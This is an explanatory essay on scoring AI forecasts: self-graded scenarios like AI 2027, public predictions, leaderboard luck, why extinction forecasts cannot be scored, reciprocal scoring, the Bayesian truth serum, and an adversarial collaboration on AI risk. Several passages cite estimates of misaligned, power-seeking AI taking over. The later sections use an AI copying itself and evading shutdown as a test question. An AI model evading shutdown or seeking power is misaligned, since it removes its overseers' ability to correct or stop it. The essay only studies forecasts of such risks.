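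Three months later, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. That put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure, but it did not update the grade for the scenario as a whole. The estimate relies on METR's judgement of how fast Anthropic was progressing, and METR considered factors from 1.3 to 3 plausible for the overall acceleration.

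A forecast can look good or bad for years before anyone can properly score it. Lifland and his colleagues, for example, quickly changed their opinion of their personal forecasts. Before *AI 2027* appeared, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030, although the group's model gave December 2028. In August he was glad he had adjusted the model's date, because 2030 then looked more accurate. In November he and his colleagues expected an even more capable system, the Superhuman AI Researcher, to arrive in 2027. If they are right, the model's earlier date was the better forecast.

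The scenario's accuracy also differs from its authors' accuracy. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but the authors' medians were later than 2027 by publication. Progress at 65% of the scenario's speed could therefore have been closer to what some of them expected.

Authors who grade their own predictions may interpret them generously, particularly those without numbers. One reader took a prediction about companies "frequently" updating their models to mean daily or weekly retraining, whereas the authors counted the more frequent release of new versions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* added that nobody can grade a claim that a model is safely aligned until something goes wrong.

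Self-grading can also be harsh. The forecasters gave themselves a very low grade for their prediction of how much AI would speed up research. They later told an outside reviewer at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario, so they had been wrong about the starting point more than about the rate of change.

An outside grader avoids the conflict of interest but still has to interpret the claims. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assesses a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The scorecard leaves the prediction of AGI by 2027 open and, using estimates from spring 2026, judges that AI revenue was well behind the essay's rough figure of $100 billion a year. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at that rate. A reviewer writing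 a few months later might have given a better grade, depending on whose revenue they thought the essay meant.

### Predictions made in public

Individual public predictions have a poor record. *2025 in AI predictions* evaluates 12 predictions about 2025 and judges one correct and one partly correct. Most of the rest overestimated AI progress. For example, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The AI critic Gary Marcus made the one correct prediction, that no single system would complete more than four of ten tasks he had set with the researcher Miles Brundage.

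As its compiler acknowledges, this sample exaggerates how optimistic named forecasters are, because people who expect impressive AI soon are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future. The verdicts also depend on definitions. For example, the compiler rejected a count of lines of code as a test of Amodei's claim, but someone else might accept it.

Judging forecasts only as right or wrong can also obscure how close they were. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics in 2025, and none did. In a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date by which AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result. If the solution is correct,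 McLau's deadline was less than a year too early and the researchers' median was about 28 years too late. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

Nate Silver and Tyler Cowen have disagreed about when AI would match the best human forecasters. In a podcast episode described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, Silver said 10 to 15 years and Cowen said one to two. In July 2026 the institute claimed that AI systems had probably reached parity, which would make Cowen's forecast much closer. However, Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, disputes what the market questions on the ForecastBench test show. The test gives forecasters the current market price, and none of the 527 it had tested by 11 August had convincingly beaten that price, so a system that merely copied it would look as good as a skilled forecaster.

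Institutional forecasts have almost no track record. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 can soon be checked. A forecaster at Redwood Research gave it a 6% chance, which will receive a Brier score of 0.0036 if powerful AI does not arrive by then and 0.88 if it does. Neither result would show whether institutions or individuals are generally better forecasters.

### Why these results cannot isolate the effect of names

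The exercises differ in much more than whether forecasters are identifiable.

| Forecasts | When made | Whom readers can identify | Who assessed them | Main error on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT | 2022 | Nobody behind a given answer | The organiser | Too slow |
| AI Digest | Around the end of 2024 | Participants who chose to be named | The organisers | Revenue too low |
| LEAP | From mid-2025 | Panelists who publish their own answers | The organiser and some panelists | Mostly too slow so far |
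| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | The authors | The authors | Mostly too fast |
| Public predictions about 2025 | 2023 to 2025 | Everyone, though some by username | A blogger | Mostly too fast |

Forecasts differ widely even when few forecasters are named, so the pattern in the table may not mean that named forecasters expect too much and anonymous ones too little. The AI Digest median for FrontierMath was 40% by the end of 2025. Todd's LEAP forecast, made months later and higher than most panelists', was 32% by the end of 2026. AI Digest mostly reached people who already expected rapid progress, while LEAP deliberately recruited people with a wider range of views.

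Differences in dates and definitions make other comparisons misleading. *AI 2027* was only about 10% too low on OpenAI's revenue, whereas the AI Digest median was almost 50% too low on the combined revenue of three companies. But *AI 2027* forecast a different quantity and was published several months later, when newer revenue figures could have been available. Its smaller error may have had nothing to do with its authors being named.

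Forecasters also differ in how much work they do. Someone filling in an optional survey may spend a few minutes on a question that a scenario's authors study for months. If the authors forecast better, the extra work could be the reason. They may have worked harder because their names would appear on the result, but someone paid to do the same work anonymously might have done equally well.

People also remember forecasters who turned out to be right. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a description of the next five years of AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander joked that Kokotajlo had got it all right, then listed some mistakes. For example, Kokotajlo had expected American restrictions on chip exports in 2024 and an AI victory over humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. When Kokotajlo and Lifland announced *AI 2027*,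 they noted in the list of authors that Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up well and that Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. These are good reasons to read their work, but they also show that the group already had unusually successful forecasters, so its accuracy doesn't show how accurate ordinary forecasters are when they sign their names.

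A forecaster's record also depends on the period it covers. AI has improved unusually quickly since 2024, so people who always expect rapid progress will have done well on most questions about benchmarks, but they could do badly if progress slows. Their success so far may come from one correct judgement about the trend, applied to many questions.

### The best of 413 forecasters

Several well-known people ranked high among the 413 on the AI Digest survey's leaderboard. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford came 14th. Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo, who work at the AI Futures Project, came 10th, 16th and 41st.

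Kokotajlo's position illustrates how much the timing of a forecast matters. He came eighth among the 138 people who answered before OpenAI announced o3's results. Most people above him on the full leaderboard could use information he did not have.

Someone will always come near the top of a large survey, even if nobody has any skill. Suppose 413 people answer ten yes-no questions by tossing a coin. The chance that a given person gets at least nine right is 11 in 1,024, so the expected number of people who do is

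413 × 11 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 4.4

A majority vote of the same people would be right on about five of the ten questions. The best individuals would seem far better than the pool, but someone who followed them the next year would gain nothing. Dominus allows for this when judging the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, since a few of them would beat the market price by luck.

Even when forecasters are skilled, some members of a good pool will be more accurate than the pooled forecast. In the XPT, the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If the same were true of the AI Digest survey and scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of participants, or 66 people, would beat the median. All five well-known forecasters could be among them, but an organiser would have had to pick someone who beat the median before the results were known.

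The results suggest that the AI Futures staff have some skill. All three who forecast and agreed to share their names finished in the top 10%, which would be unlikely if the rankings were pure luck. They did particularly well on Cybench and on public concern about AI. But they may have shared information and opinions, which would make their three results weaker evidence than three independent ones. Nobody knows whether they would have forecast differently without their names attached. Lifland, who had decided how to score the survey and resolve its questions, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

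A good one-year forecast is also limited evidence about the longer term. Cotra's 2020 report, known as "Bio Anchors", estimated how much computing power AGI would need and used this to forecast AGI around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that this date is no longer plausible, although the report correctly predicted the growth in computing power. The report's main error was in how quickly it expected better algorithms to reduce the computing power needed. Cotra had already changed her date to 2040 by 2022, but it is too early to score either forecast.

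None of these projects decided at random whose names to publish, so none of them can separate the effect of naming from differences between the people. A survey the size of AI Digest's would be large enough for a randomised comparison, if everyone agreed in advance to be either named or anonymous. With 200 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between their average scores would be

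√(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1 standard deviations

A difference of 0.2 standard deviations in individual accuracy would then be twice its standard error. The effect on pooled forecasts would be harder to measure, because each question would give only one pair of medians to compare, however many people answered it.

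## Forecasts of AI catastrophe, which cannot be checked in time

Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no track record, not even the short one that forecasters of AI benchmarks have. Most catastrophe forecasts have deadlines in 2070 or 2100, and the event they describe could happen at most once.

### Why scoring breaks down

The Brier score encourages honesty because a forecaster expects a penalty for a wrong number whether or not the event happens. Extinction removes half of that penalty. Suppose someone believes that AI will cause human extinction with probability *p* and reports *q*. If it happens, nobody will be left to calculate the score, so the only penalty the forecaster can expect is

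(1 − *p*)*q*²

This is smallest when *q* is zero, whatever the value of *p*. So a person who believes the probability is 25% would get the best score anyone will ever see by reporting 0%.

Bets have the same problem. A contract that pays $100 if humanity dies out is worthless because no one would be alive to collect. Survivors of a smaller catastrophe could collect, but $100 paid in 2100 is worth only about $2.70 today at an interest rate of 5%.

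Observers also learn very little by waiting. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the years, and another gives 0.1%. The first forecast implies a 97% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the second implies that this is almost certain. After ten such years, a reader who began by giving each forecaster a 50% chance of being right should give the second just under 51%. Forecasters who expect the danger to come from much more capable AI could also reply that those ten years were too early to count.

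Events are therefore unlikely to test such estimates during the careers of the people who sign them, and an organiser cannot learn whose estimates deserve more weight. Lifland faced this problem when he published the estimates of Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group he had helped to start, whose members had strong records on other questions. He ranked sources by his own judgement: first, individuals with good judgement who had spent a long time on AI risk; second, his own group's pooled forecast; and third, superforecasters. He admitted that he was biased about the last two.

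### How far the estimates differ

In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The tournament counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. The medians were about 2% and 12% for a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

Samotsvety gave a 25% chance that AI with goals its developers did not intend would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came before AI capable of doing so. Its 11 forecasters ranged from 3% to 91.5%, and Lifland pooled their answers by removing the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the odds. The five who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining had a pooled estimate of 14%. Lifland published his own estimate, 35%, and thanked the other ten participants by name but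 did not say which of them gave which number.

One reader asked why the group's figure was ten times the 2–2.5% that Metaculus forecasts implied. One reason is that the Metaculus questions covered catastrophes that kill a large share of humanity, whereas people could survive a takeover. Lifland also thought that Metaculus encouraged quick forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done as much work as reading the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on AI systems that seek power, which most Samotsvety members had at least read. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* found the Samotsvety and XPT figures hard to compare, but thought the gap was large enough to suggest real disagreement.

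Carlsmith's report makes individuals' forecasts easier to compare. He divided the path to an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, into six steps and multiplied their probabilities. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, his final estimate was above 10%, and reviewers using the same framework reached very different results. The highest estimate came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the lowest from the philosopher David Thorstad.

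| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Metaculus | AI kills a large share of humanity | 2100 | 2–2.5% |
| Samotsvety | Misaligned AI takes over, barring an earlier catastrophe | 2100 | 25% |
| Soares | Power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2070 | Above 77% |
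| Kokotajlo | Same | 2070 | About 65% |
| Carlsmith | Same | 2070 | Above 10% |
| Aschenbrenner | Same | 2070 | 0.5% |
| Thorstad | Same | 2070 | 0.00002% |

Soares's and Thorstad's estimates for the same event by the same deadline differ by a factor of nearly four million. Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can turn moderate disagreements into enormous ones. Someone who gives each of six steps a 90% chance gets 53% overall, while someone who gives each a 50% chance gets 1.6%.

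Other named estimates become vaguer as people repeat them. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* lists undated extinction estimates of 20% from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and 19% from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. In a 2023 post, Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within those ten years. Any of the three could appear as "Christiano's estimate" in a list of named forecasts. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* gives AI a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, but its author calls the number poorly thought out and only weakly endorses it.

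A forecast can depend more on the format of the answer than on who gives it. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Publishing or hiding respondents' names is unlikely to change the answers that much.

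*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends assessing the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe separately from the strength of the evidence against one. Suppose an analyst thinks that 10% of the weight of evidence supports a catastrophe, 40% counts against it and the remaining 50% supports neither side. The analyst can report a range from 10% to 60%. A single estimate of 35% would hide how little the analyst knows, though nobody could score either the estimate or the range.

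### Predicting what another group will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method that the XPT's organisers drew on for questions about the distant future. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them at random into two teams that cannot communicate. Everyone then predicts the other team's median forecast, and the organiser pays them for coming close.

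A forecaster who expects the other team to be skilled and careful should report her best estimate of the truth, because it is also her best guess of what they will say. But other strategies can work too. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who each forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next hundred years and win a prize only if all three agree. They could say 500 million after serious research, 100 million after a quick search, or zero after no work. If everyone expects the others to say zero, nobody gains by doing the research. If they know that one of them always works hard, the others have to do the same to match that person's answer.

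Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership more strictly anonymous. Delphi studies use anonymity too, but to protect members from social pressure rather than to prevent collusion.

They tested the incentive on ten questions that resolved within a month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on actual outcomes, another competed for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. The table shows each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

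| What determined the prize | Middle forecasts | Full set of five forecasts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

People who had to match the superforecasters gave middle forecasts about as accurate as those of people scored on outcomes. The matching group did slightly but significantly worse on the full set of forecasts, which includes the very high and low values that matter most for catastrophes. Both groups beat the lottery group.

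As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out, this was not quite reciprocal scoring, because participants predicted a separate panel that did not have to predict them. The superforecasters on that panel were competing to predict actual outcomes, which gave them a reason to be accurate, but two teams forecasting extinction cannot be scored against the outcome.

Suppose Iris believes AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, but expects the other team's median forecast to be 1%. If the organiser penalises squared distance from that median in percentage points, she expects a penalty of 81 for reporting 10% and none for reporting 1%. If everyone who privately believes 10% reasons as she does, both teams will report 1% and get perfect scores.

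Karger and colleagues consider a similar problem, in which a forecaster ignores useful information because the other team may not have it. They recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Sharing works for facts that somebody can look up, but it helps much less when both teams have read the same arguments about AI and Iris merely finds them more convincing than the others do.

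In their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They suggest asking forecasters for both their own view on each long-range question and their prediction of the other team's view. An organiser who did this could at least see both of Iris's answers, 10% and 1%.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

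In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed another method, the Bayesian truth serum, which can reward people who expect to be in a minority. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The organiser gives a higher score to an answer that is more common than people predicted.

Suppose 100 panelists say whether they think the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 is above 5%. Forty say yes and 60 say no. Those who say yes predict on average that 35% of the panel will agree with them, while those who say no predict that only 20% will say yes. To combine the predictions, the organiser takes their geometric mean, which is about 25% for yes and 74% for no. The scores are

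- yes: ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 0.47
- no: ln(0.60 ÷ 0.74) ≈ −0.21

The minority answer wins because 40% is more than the panel expected. People also earn points for predicting the split accurately, so they have no reason to lower their predictions to make their own answers look surprisingly common.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who finds the case for a takeover persuasive should expect more people to share that view than a sceptic would expect, and so should expect the panel to underestimate how common it is. In Prelec's model, honesty is then the best strategy if everyone else is honest, the group is large and its members start from the same assumptions about how opinions are distributed. Karger and colleagues cite later research in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest.

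Honest answers can still be wrong. If the 40 people who said yes had all relied on the same mistaken essay, and the others did not know how many had read it, "yes" would be surprisingly common and earn the higher score. The method could reveal that people have been hiding their fear of AI, or their doubts about the danger, but not whether they are right.

### When a vote replaces an outcome

LEAP's question about "rapid" AI progress also used other people's judgement as the standard, because panelists forecast how the panel would vote. One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the average answer, 23%, as a probability by citing research on similar methods, including reciprocal scoring. In November 2025 a critic compared the question to an election, in which a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. The institute had corrected the wording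 by early December.

The share and the probability do match if a forecaster expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. Suppose Lena gives a 51% chance to changes so dramatic that every panelist will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. Her best answer under LEAP's squared-error scoring is

0.51 × 100% + 0.49 × 0% = 51%

When forecasters expect a divided vote, their own beliefs about a question can differ from their predictions of how the vote will go. An organiser who used a vote to settle forecasts of AI catastrophe would therefore get a mixture of beliefs about the danger and beliefs about the voters. The worst outcomes would also prevent the vote from taking place.

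### Near-term questions that could change minds

An organiser can instead look for events whose outcome will be known within a few years and should change people's estimates of the long-term risk. Karger and colleagues propose a measure for choosing these events. Forecasters estimate the chance of catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't. The organiser then divides the difference between the two average estimates by the typical spread of the forecasts in each case.

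Suppose forecasters' average probability of catastrophe is 13% if AI masters software engineering by 2030 and 1% if it doesn't, with standard deviations of 6 and 2 points. Ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero, the measure is the 12-point difference divided by the average standard deviation of 4 points, which is 3. It should be close to zero for a question about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series. Because the measure divides by disagreement, questions score higher when forecasters interpret them in the same way, even if the forecasters are all mistaken about how the event relates to catastrophe.

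For a question to narrow a disagreement between two people, they must also expect different answers to it. Suppose Jo gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance and Kim gives it 1%. They consider whether evaluators will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

| | Jo | Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 24% | 5.5% |
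| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 14% | 0.5% |

The gap would be 18.5 points after the finding and 13.5 without it. The expected gap is 0.6 × 18.5 + 0.4 × 13.5 = 16.5 points by Jo's probabilities and 14 by Kim's. If they agreed on the chance of the finding, the expected gap would still be 19 points, because each person's possible new estimates have to average out to their present one.

Unlike the other substitutes, the near-term event has a real outcome that an organiser can score. But that outcome can test only whether Jo or Kim was better at forecasting the finding, not whether a system that evades shutdown really makes catastrophe more likely. If both are wrong about that, their forecasts of catastrophe may converge while becoming less accurate.

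### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk to look for such questions. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a journal version. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism community.

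Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote comments and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
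| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Many participants said the arguments they heard during the project were not why their estimates had changed. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so a lack of understanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. Some readers still thought the sceptics had missed an important argument, that human survival requires many things to go right.

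The groups agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. They disagreed about what would follow, including how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that other species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

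One of the best near-term questions was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would report that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected one of the top questions to close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 points between the median pair of participants, or about 5% of the gap. Questions about AI's short-term economic effects and many of its capabilities would close even less of it. The questions that would most change one side's mind were mostly different from those that would most change the other's.

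Both sides said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. This could be sensible, since a respected colleague may have noticed something they missed, but it could also stop a whole group from changing its views because everyone is waiting for someone else to go first. The institute's *adversarial-collab* dataset lists each participant's answers and camp under an alias, so readers can study how one person's beliefs fit together.

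### Short-run accuracy and views of long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute found that, in the XPT, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved short-term questions and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. Readers therefore get little help from that short-term record in choosing between forecasters who are worried about AI and those who are not.

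A weak relationship between forecasting skill and estimates of AI risk could have gone undetected. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3 in either direction, but luck causes 70% of the variation in accuracy scores. The expected correlation between those scores and the risk estimates is then only 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16. A study of 169 people would detect a correlation that small only a little more than half the time, and the XPT's high dropout rate made its effective sample smaller. Most of the resolved questions also had nothing to do with AI.

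The experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did, and they also gave higher estimates of the danger from AI. Their better record on progress does not by itself show that they are right about the danger, because someone can be right about AI's abilities and wrong about the harm it will do. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration expected very capable AI by 2100 about as confidently as the concerned group did, but thought it less dangerous.

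More XPT questions and most of the adversarial collaboration's questions will resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute expects the results to show which camp better forecast AI up to 2030, but leaves open how much to trust that camp's forecasts for 2100.
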